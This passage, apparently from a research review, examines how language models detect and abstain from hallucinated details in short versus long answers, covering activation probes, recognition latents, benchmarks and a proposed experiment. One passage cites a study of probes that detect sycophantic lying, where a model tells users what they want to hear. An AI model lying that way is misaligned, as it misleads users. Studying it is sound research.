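Besides length, the two training sets differ in the number and clarity of their labels. For the short set, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Each short example has one detail with a clear-cut label, while a long example has many details, including half-known ones, with noisier labels. With the same number of examples, the long-trained probe is therefore trained on many more labelled details.

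### Explanations for the gap

One explanation is that short and long answers involve two different signals. In a trivia answer, the signal might reflect whether the model can recall the requested fact, while in a paragraph it might reflect whether an unrequested detail fits the rest of the text. If long answers contain both requested and unrequested details, a probe trained on them would learn both signals and a probe trained on trivia would learn only the first, which would explain the asymmetry. This predicts that trivia-trained probes will work on details the user requested and fail on extras such as the teammate, however much trivia they are trained on.

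Alternatively, the model may have a single signal that it represents differently at different positions. A trivia answer comes right after the question, while a detail in the fourth sentence follows other claims, some of them false. The signal might therefore lie along a somewhat different direction in later sentences, or be clearest in a different layer or token. If so, a probe trained on trivia should do well on the first details of a paragraph and worse on later ones. Using a small amount of long text to adjust only the probe's layer, token and direction should close most of the gap.

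The third possibility is that the signal is the same everywhere, but trivia questions are too uniform for a probe to learn it. A probe trained on one kind of question can succeed by using cues that happen to accompany wrong trivia answers. If so, training on more varied short questions should close the gap without any long text. Obeso and colleagues found that more of the same trivia did not close it, which both this explanation and the two-signal explanation predict.

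*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shows that probes can transfer poorly between kinds of falsehood even when those kinds share a signal. It tested linear probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B to detect several kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to plain factual statements. Probes trained on a kind of lying that inverts what the listener expects did worse than chance on those statements, with an AUROC of about 0.28. But probes trained on all the kinds together did well on each one, so at least one direction worked for all of them.

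Obeso and colleagues also got their best overall results from a mixture of long and short text. But a probe could do well on a mixture even if the model had separate signals for short and long answers. Suppose that hallucinated details differ from true ones only along a first axis in short answers and only along a second axis in long ones. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ would detect both. A clearer test would be to learn a direction from short answers, change the model's activation along it in the middle of a paragraph, and check whether the model hedges more.

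Too little variety in the short training data seems the simplest of the three explanations, because the training sets differ in so many ways besides length. If short and long answers relied on wholly separate signals, probes trained on long answers would be unlikely to work on short ones, unless long text teaches both signals. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in abstention training, where long examples helped short answers more than short examples helped long ones. A short dataset with too little variety could cause both patterns, so the similarity is weak evidence that they involve the same internal signal.

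Later tests give mixed evidence on how well token-level probes generalise. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) applied the probes that Obeso and colleagues had released to answers averaging 37.5 words in three other datasets, XSum, CNN and PubMedQA, and found that they did about as well as chance. XSum and CNN contain news summaries, where a typical error contradicts the article but may be consistent with what the model knows about the world. Obeso and colleagues had said that their method doesn't target such errors. The result therefore shows a limit on what their probes detect more than it counts against a signal for invented facts.

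Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. Using Qwen2.5 7B and the same released labels, they report an AUROC of 0.953 on LongFact, against 0.902 for a linear probe. The gain was larger on short answers, where the AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.922. This would suggest that part of the signal that carries over from long to short text isn't linear. But the figures may be unreliable, because the accuracy reported for each probe equals its AUROC to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures. Perplexity also scores 0.30 on TriviaQA, far below chance, whereas it scored 0.90 for Llama 3.1 8B in the original study.

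### Abstaining when the probe score is high

A signal that a probe can read could also trigger abstention. As a proof of concept, Obeso and colleagues monitored the probe's score at every token while models answered SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. If any score passed a threshold, they stopped the model and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know". They used probes with adapters trained to leave the model's ordinary output almost unchanged.

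With a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on the attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The next table gives the results for all five models as answers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Correct answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 |
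| Mistral Small 24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 |

The monitor removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers but also 46% to 71% of the correct ones. The researchers call this trade-off impractical for real use, where people expect a model to be helpful as well as accurate.

They tested the method only on short questions, and it would not transfer directly to paragraphs. Suppose a paragraph contains 20 true details and the monitor wrongly flags each one with a probability of 10%. If the mistakes are independent, only 12% of such paragraphs would pass without a flag ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). Stopping at the first high score makes sense when a reply contains one fact, but for a paragraph the method would need a way to drop or correct a single detail.

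The experiment also shows that the models leave useful information unused. Llama 3.3 70B attempted about three-quarters of the questions, yet an outside monitor could use its activations to remove most of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B already declined about 90% of the questions on its own, so it may use some of this information itself. The monitor still raised its accuracy on the remaining questions from 19.7% to 48.8%.

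The models also struggle to identify hallucinations in their own long answers when asked. Obeso and colleagues picked sentences from a model's own reply and asked it whether each contained a hallucination. AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question improved the results only slightly. The researchers' probes remained accurate on long text, declining much less with length than the models' own judgments did.

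When the researchers trained the adapters with little constraint on the model's output and placed the probe at the final layer, the models unexpectedly seemed to become more cautious. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B still gave the wrong name for a referee but added that it couldn't confirm it. The probe's labels don't reward hedging, so sharpening the model's representation of invented details may have made hedging more likely. The evidence is a few hand-picked examples, and the adapters also changed the output in other ways.

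### Prompting a model to retract a detail

A monitor can flag a suspect detail and let the model decide whether to change it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards*. One probe marks the details in the model's long answers, and a second estimates whether each is hallucinated, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. When the second probe flags a detail, the researchers use a separate prompt to have the model maintain, retract or correct it. They can then insert the response into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

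They also trained the model, using two more probes to reward good retractions and good corrections. The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model inventing less in its own writing, 13 from the corrections themselves and 35 from the model making fewer new errors after corrections were inserted into its unfinished answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results, so the labels and judgments may share some of its mistakes.

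The 10 points are the part most relevant to abstention without a monitor. The trained model averaged 63.4 checkable details per answer when it wrote alone, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it wasn't simply saying less. But the improvement was small compared with the effect of the monitor and inserted responses, which gave a reduction of around 31% with the original model. Gemma could already retract many of its invented details once something outside it identified them, and training it to do so well did little to make it avoid them without the monitor.

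Probes on the model's activations were also better at judging its corrections than the model itself. Prasad and colleagues sampled up to 256 responses to each flagged detail and picked the best using either the probes or Gemma's own scores from 1 to 10. With 256 samples, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's.

A similar gap is visible from behaviour alone when models invent references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models gave inconsistent author lists for references they had invented but accurate ones for real references. Asking a model about a title thus gave evidence that the reference was invented, even though the model had written it anyway.

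### When the signal arrives

To keep an invented name out of the text, a model would need a signal before it starts writing the name. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports linear directions that separate correct from incorrect recall before the model writes the fact, and presents this as different from recognising an entity. Such a signal would suit the Karpathy case, where it could in principle act just before the model writes a teammate's name. But the paper's tests used a dataset built for factual recall, so it is unclear whether the signal would still work several sentences into a biography.

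Even an early signal might miss some errors. The false claim that Magic Johnson played for the Chicago Bulls would probably be what Cheang and colleagues call an associated hallucination, which looks much like correct recall inside a model. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that a model can get a fact right when asked about it alone but wrong in a longer query. A signal that predicts recall on a short question would wrongly mark such a fact as reliable unless it also reflected the context.

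### Running the known-entity latents over a paragraph

No published experiment found so far measures the known-entity and unknown-entity latents on paragraphs that a model writes. *HalluSAE* comes close, but it selects SAE features by their association with errors and doesn't examine whether the model recognizes an entity.

Most of the materials for such an experiment already exist. Ferrando and colleagues identified recognition latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Obeso and colleagues collected labelled long answers from the chat versions of both models. A researcher could record the latents at the last token of each name in those answers, then quiz the model separately about each name to establish whether it counts as known. If the unknown-entity latent fired on both obscure real reserves and invented ones, but not on Magic Johnson, the recognition signal would be present in the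 model's own text and distinct from a signal of invention. If the latent fired on neither kind of reserve in the answers but did fire on the same names in a prompt, premise 4 would fail at its first step.

The comparison would have to leave out much of the labelled text, including all the dates. A recognition signal tracks whether a name is familiar, so even one that worked perfectly in long answers would do little to stop a model from writing a wrong year.

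## Whether the shared mechanism explains abstention in paragraphs

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues made the closest direct comparison of short and long answers, and they also compared the parts of the model that produced each answer. They scored correctness, not abstention, so their results are only indirect evidence about abstention.

### The same five facts, alone and together

The SLAQ benchmark covers 600 Wikipedia topics in 15 categories, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long request that lists all five. A request about the Punic Wars, for example, asks when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash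 marked each fact as right or wrong.

In nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts were either right in both formats or wrong in both, and more were wrong in both than right in both. In the long answers, accuracy fell by about 5 points with each additional fact requested. Right and wrong answers also came in runs. The chance of getting the next fact right rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three errors.

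Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum, and suggest that successes reinforce each other and errors compound. But the runs could appear even if no answer affected the next, because a model that gets four facts about a topic right probably knows the topic well. Suppose that a model correctly answers 60% of questions about popular topics and 20% of those about obscure ones, with no answer affecting the next. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly popular, so the chance that the fifth is correct is about 60%. After three errors, the topic is probably obscure, and the chance that the next answer is correct is about 25%. These hypothetical figures are close to the reported ones, so the runs are weak evidence that one answer in a paragraph affects the next.

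Differences between topics can't explain the decline with position, since every topic contributes to all five positions. But o3-mini may have tended to put the most basic question first, which would make the later questions harder in either format. If accuracy on the short questions also fell from the first question to the fifth, part of the decline would not be due to length.

SLAQ can't detect abstention. Gemini's grading instructions have no category for it and give 0 to any answer that doesn't address the question, so "I don't know" should score the same as a wrong answer. If a model declined a question asked alone but invented an answer to it in a paragraph, SLAQ would count the two replies as consistent, although this change in behaviour matters most here. Abstentions were probably rare anyway, because the prompts asked for a factual one-sentence reply to each short question and told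 the models to answer everything in the long request.

### Which components produce the answers

For the internal comparison, the researchers used 240 facts from four small Qwen models. Half of the facts were right in both formats and half were right in only one. For each answer, they switched off every attention head and MLP in turn and measured how far the score of an answer token fell:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{z_{\text{intact}} - z_{\text{switched off}}}{z_{\text{intact}}}.$$

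They then added components in order of importance until the set recovered at least 90% of the original score. This gave one set for the short answer and another for the long one. The overlap is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one, averaged over matched tokens of the two answers.

The overlap was 0.316 for consistent facts and 0.272 for inconsistent ones. If each set had 100 components, they would share about 48 for a consistent fact and 43 for an inconsistent one. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that inconsistent answers come from different internal mechanisms.

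The overlap looks low even for consistent facts, but the study doesn't show how much overlap to expect. Two wordings of the same short question might also share only about half of their components. The gap between 0.316 and 0.272 may simply come from differences in the tokens the model writes. It usually writes much the same tokens in both formats when it gets a fact right in both, but different tokens when it gets the fact right in only one, and different tokens probably depend on different components whatever the length of the answer. The comparison also leaves out facts that the model got wrong in both formats, the ones on which it would most often need to abstain.

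The researchers trained a classifier on six measures of similarity to predict whether a fact was consistent. They report its accuracy as 78% in the abstract but 76% in the results section and figure, where guessing would give 50%. They also report an AUROC of 0.85 in the introduction but 0.81 in the results. The similarity between the two answers' rankings of attention heads by importance reached 0.83 on its own, so the other five measures added little. A model couldn't use this classifier to decide when to abstain, because the measures require both finished answers.

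### Learning to answer one form of request

A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it because of how the request is worded. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia 410M, a very small open model, on invented countries and their capitals. One copy was first trained on facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and the other on the same facts written in five forms, including a question and an instruction. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals, always as statements.

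Both copies could complete the new statements almost perfectly. When the request was a list entry ("- Capital of X:"), a form neither copy had seen in training, the copy that had seen only statements never gave the right capital, while the copy that had seen five forms did so 97.7% of the time. With early practice on currencies, the rate was 90%, and with practice on capitals matched to the wrong countries, it was 64%. The copy that had seen five forms had therefore learned a way of responding to requests that it could apply to facts it had not yet seen.

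This transfer depended on the words just before the answer. Requests that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the practised forms improved little. For example, accuracy on "X's capital is" rose only from 4% to 17%. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the request did not change which forms worked.

The researchers traced the effect to the residual stream at the last token before the answer. Copying this vector from a statement into a failing list entry raised accuracy from 0% to 96%, and copying it in the other direction cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Copying the vector at the entity token instead had no effect.

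If abstention works in a similar way, training on short questions would teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is in the kind of internal state that follows a question. The state after "He was born in", halfway through a biography, is different, so the model might not abstain there even if it has the same information about the person. Adding a few hedged paragraphs to the training data might extend abstention to paragraphs about many entities, by analogy with a result from Jang and colleagues. When they wrote 5% of the new facts in other request forms, accuracy on "The capital of X:" reached 72%, compared with 2% when they wrote all of them as plain statements.

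That remains an analogy, because the experiments involved neither abstention nor paragraphs. The effect may also be weaker in models with richer training, since Qwen2.5 1.5B could retrieve 60% of the facts from list entries without practice on other forms.

### Four explanations

Four accounts of the internal mechanism make different predictions about abstention in paragraphs:

- **Single gate:** recognition controls one tendency to decline, and the model applies it wherever it is about to state a fact, in short and long answers alike.
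- **Topic switch-off:** recognising the subject of the request suppresses abstention for the whole reply, including the parts about other people.
- **Unread signal:** the model's internal state distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names throughout a paragraph, but this affects abstention only at the first token.
- **Different components:** the model retrieves facts in a paragraph with partly different heads and MLPs, so what it can recall, and any signal of doubt, may differ from those on a short question.

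More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. Each also needs to be tested separately on an unknown entity in the prompt, a missing fact about a known entity, and an unknown entity that the model introduces, because their predictions differ across these situations.

### An unknown entity in the prompt

If a model declines short questions about Wilson Brown and a user asks it for a paragraph on his career, three of the explanations predict that it will decline again. Under the single-gate and topic switch-off explanations, nothing has suppressed the tendency to decline. Under the unread-signal explanation, the model still uses recognition at the first token, where it has to choose between an apology and a biography. Only the different-components explanation allows the model to decline the question but write the biography, because the two requests end differently.

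If the model writes the biography, its later behaviour helps distinguish the two accounts. If a single gate controls abstention, the model should hedge or stop when it reaches Brown's birthplace, because the name is as unfamiliar as before. If the model stops reading the signal after the first token, it should keep inventing details. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped partway through a steered reply about Josh Batson, and a few unsteered replies in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* also changed from answers to abstentions. Since models sometimes abstain after the first token, the second account can describe only a tendency.

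*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* measured the margin before the reply began to avoid path dependence, the influence of what a model has already written on what it writes next. In a biography, path dependence could be the main reason the model continues. Once it has written that Brown was a point guard from Ohio, going on to his college is easier than saying that he may not exist.

There is little evidence on unknown entities, because the *UNCLE* benchmark scores single facts and doesn't separate unknown entities from missing facts about known ones. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, training on biographies led Mistral to decline to write many biographies but few plot summaries, which is hard to explain with a mechanism that responds only to unfamiliar names.

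### A missing fact about a known entity

A paragraph about Michael Jordan mixes facts that the model has learned with facts that it hasn't. If abstention depended only on recognising his name, the model should state the unknown facts confidently in both short answers and paragraphs. But in *UNCLE*, after training on short questions, Llama 3 8B flagged far more unknown facts in short answers than in paragraphs, although it presumably recognised many of the entities. On short questions, the model therefore seems to use something more specific than recognition, perhaps whether it can recall the requested fact. A single gate that also responded to recall could explain the short answers, but it should then have worked about as well in paragraphs.

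Topic switch-off explains why the model rarely hedges about Jordan, but not why it hedges less in paragraphs, because his name also appears in short questions. To explain that difference, suppression would have to grow as the reply goes on, for example because the name keeps reappearing. Topic switch-off also predicts that, among facts a model hasn't learned, the model hedges less about famous people than about obscure ones. Cheang and colleagues found something similar on short prompts, where errors about popular subjects more often drew on real associations. Sorting the *UNCLE* paragraphs by the fame of their subjects would test the prediction on long answers.

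The most natural explanation is that the model has a signal of doubt but does not use it while writing the paragraph. The model recognises Jordan, so it is right to begin an answer, and any doubt about a particular fact arises only later. Information about the doubtful facts is available, since probes can detect invented details in paragraphs and Gemma 3 12B can retract many of them when a separate prompt asks it to.

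*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact* adds evidence that abstention is tied to where the answer is given. When models reasoned before answering true-or-false questions with an "Unknown" option, they abstained far less readily in their reasoning than in their final answers. This doesn't mean that they knew the answers and suppressed them, because when they abstained, 40.6% of the reasoning texts pointed to the correct answer and 37.4% to the opposite one, close to an even split.

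If a model uses different components for short answers and paragraphs, that could explain why it gets a fact right on its own and wrong in a paragraph, as in SLAQ. But if recall is worse in paragraphs, a model that responds to its own uncertainty should hedge more there, and most models hedge less. To account for this, the explanation also has to assume that whatever triggers abstention works less well in paragraphs.

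### An unknown entity that the model introduces

If a single gate controls abstention, the model should hedge soon after it writes an obscure teammate's name in the paragraph about Jordan. Under topic switch-off, Jordan's familiarity also keeps the model from hedging about the teammate. If the signal is unread, the model writes the same confident sentence even though its internal state marks the teammate as unfamiliar, because that state doesn't affect the next words. If different components control abstention in paragraphs, the signal at the teammate's name might differ from the signal at the same name in a prompt.

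Obeso and colleagues' results count somewhat against the last possibility, since their probes worked almost as well on text written by other models. But those probes detect invented details, not unfamiliar names.

Topic switch-off and an unread signal predict the same text, so only an intervention can distinguish them. A researcher could keep the text fixed and replace the recognition value at each mention of Jordan with one from an unfamiliar name. If Jordan's familiarity suppresses abstention, the model should start to hedge about the teammate. If the model doesn't use the signal, the paragraph should continue as before.

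The table sets out the main predictions and the results that bear on them.

| Explanation | Prediction for paragraphs | Supporting results | Results that strain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gate | Similar abstention at both lengths for the same unknown entity or fact | A probe at the name predicts accuracy in both short answers and biographies | Short-trained Llama flags 39% of unknown facts in short answers and 13% in paragraphs |
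| Topic switch-off | Less hedging about famous subjects, even when the facts are equally unknown | Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises Karpathy and names a paper he didn't write | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B abstain on about 30% of short questions about known entities |
| Unread signal | The model states details confidently that a probe marks as doubtful | Probes detect invented details, and Gemma 3 12B retracts many when prompted | Some replies begin as answers and turn into abstentions |
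| Different components | Facts that the model recalls on short questions go missing in paragraphs | Accuracy falls in long requests, and request form affects recall | Poorer recall should make a model hedge more, not less |

These results best fit the explanation that models have an internal signal they don't use. But most of the evidence for this comes from signals that a detail is invented, and researchers measured the signals, the training effects and the retractions in different models.

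### The missing experiment

An experiment that could separate the four explanations would follow one model through abstention training and test it at both lengths:

1. Train the model to abstain on short questions only, and test it on other entities.
2. Before and after training, record the recognition signal at each name, both in prompts and in the model's own paragraphs.
3. Before and after training, measure how strongly the model leans towards answering, at the first token and just before each fact in a paragraph.
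4. Exchange ordinary values of the signal between known and unknown names, within each format and across formats, and count how often the model abstains.

Recognition latents and labelled paragraphs exist for both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version of Gemma would be the better choice because it answers many short questions wrongly, which leaves more room for training to improve it.

The experiment also needs a control model trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, assigned to questions at random. If the control hedges as much in paragraphs as the properly trained model, then a general tendency to hedge carries over to paragraphs, rather than a link between hedging and recognition.

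In the middle of a sentence, the third step needs a substitute for the commit-abstain margin. One option is to stop the model just before it states a fact, sample many continuations, and sort them into those that state the fact and those that hedge or admit ignorance. At position $t$, the leaning is then

$$m_t = \ln\frac{n_{\text{state}}}{n_{\text{hedge}}}.$$

If 30 continuations state a birthplace and 10 hedge, $m_t = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The researcher would have to count omissions separately, since a model can avoid an error by changing the subject.

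The exchanges can follow Che and Li's tests, with two changes. First, a paragraph repeats its subject's name, so an edit has to cover every mention, or the model can recover the original signal from the next one. Second, values have to be exchanged between short questions and paragraphs. If a value from a short question changes abstention in a paragraph as much as a value from another paragraph does, the two formats probably share the signal. If only values from paragraphs change abstention, the formats represent recognition differently. If values from both formats change abstention at the first token but neither changes $m_t$ later on, the model doesn't use the signal later in the paragraph.

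The exchange tests also need a natural contrast to explain, and Che and Li ran them only when it was clearly above zero. In the *UNCLE* paragraphs, the contrast for short-trained Llama was about 4 points, and the margin of error with 400 facts of each kind would be about the same. Detecting the contrast reliably would take about 1,000 facts of each kind, and estimating what share of it one signal accounts for would take many more. Including a model trained on both lengths would therefore help, because it hedges more in paragraphs.

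### Parts of the experiment that researchers have run

Several researchers have intervened while a model was writing a long reply. Brzezinka's familiarity steering in Gemma 4 12B acted on every token, but used a fixed push rather than values from ordinary text. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models during generation along the directions its probes had found, to test whether their output became factual. As its title indicates, it concluded that directions which detect errors don't correct them. That would leave open whether steering can make a model hedge, since hedging doesn't require finding the right fact.

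*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a method that intervenes midway through long reasoning. When the predicted probability that a question is unanswerable passes a threshold, the method reinforces that recognition to make the model more likely to abstain at the end. The paper argues that a reasoning model may recognise that a question is unanswerable but lack the confidence to act on it. This finding and the work of Xiros and colleagues on unsolvable mathematics problems both resemble cases where a model has a signal but does not use it. But in both studies the reply ends with an answer, whereas a biography does not.

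*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models on short- and long-answer questions together. The long-answer questions come partly from TriviaQA, as do many of the short-answer ones, which removes some of the difference in subject matter that complicates the *UNCLE* comparison. But because the models were trained on both formats, the results can't show what would carry over to long answers from training on short ones alone.

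Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, come closest to the first two steps. They trained only on short questions and measured how the model's internal states changed. They asked each question ten times, counted it as known if at least seven answers were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the question. For an unknown question $x$, they set the target

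$$\mathbf{t}(x) = \mathbf{a}(x) + \alpha\,(\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{unknown}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{known}}),$$

where $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the original vector and the bars mark averages over each group. For a known question, they pushed the other way. They then trained part of one layer to produce the shifted vectors by itself, so that the model no longer needed steering.

On PopQA, the share of unknown questions that the model tried to answer fell from 74% to 23%, while accuracy on known questions fell from 91% to 84%. As training progressed, the vectors for known and unknown questions moved further apart and the model answered fewer unknown questions, and the two changes were closely correlated ($R^2 = 0.945$). This suggests that a sharper internal distinction can produce more abstention on short questions, which is one way for premise 3 to be true. But this training directly rewards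 the sharper distinction, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary abstention training, which rewards only the replies.

The change also carried over to EntityQA, a set of short questions built from the entities that Ferrando and colleagues used. After training on TriviaQA, the model attempted 12% of EntityQA's unknown questions, down from a reported 50.7%. However, the same study gives identical starting figures, for both attempts and accuracy, on TriviaQA's web questions. One set of figures may be a copying error, so the size of the improvement on EntityQA is uncertain.

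Yang, Qiu and colleagues name long answers as a direction for future work. Their method would suit an experiment on them because it changes one layer at a known place. Training adjusted the new weights only for the last token of a question, but they operate at every token of a paragraph. Testing the trained model on the paired questions in *UNCLE* would show whether a sharper distinction learned at that last token also leads the model to hedge later in a paragraph.
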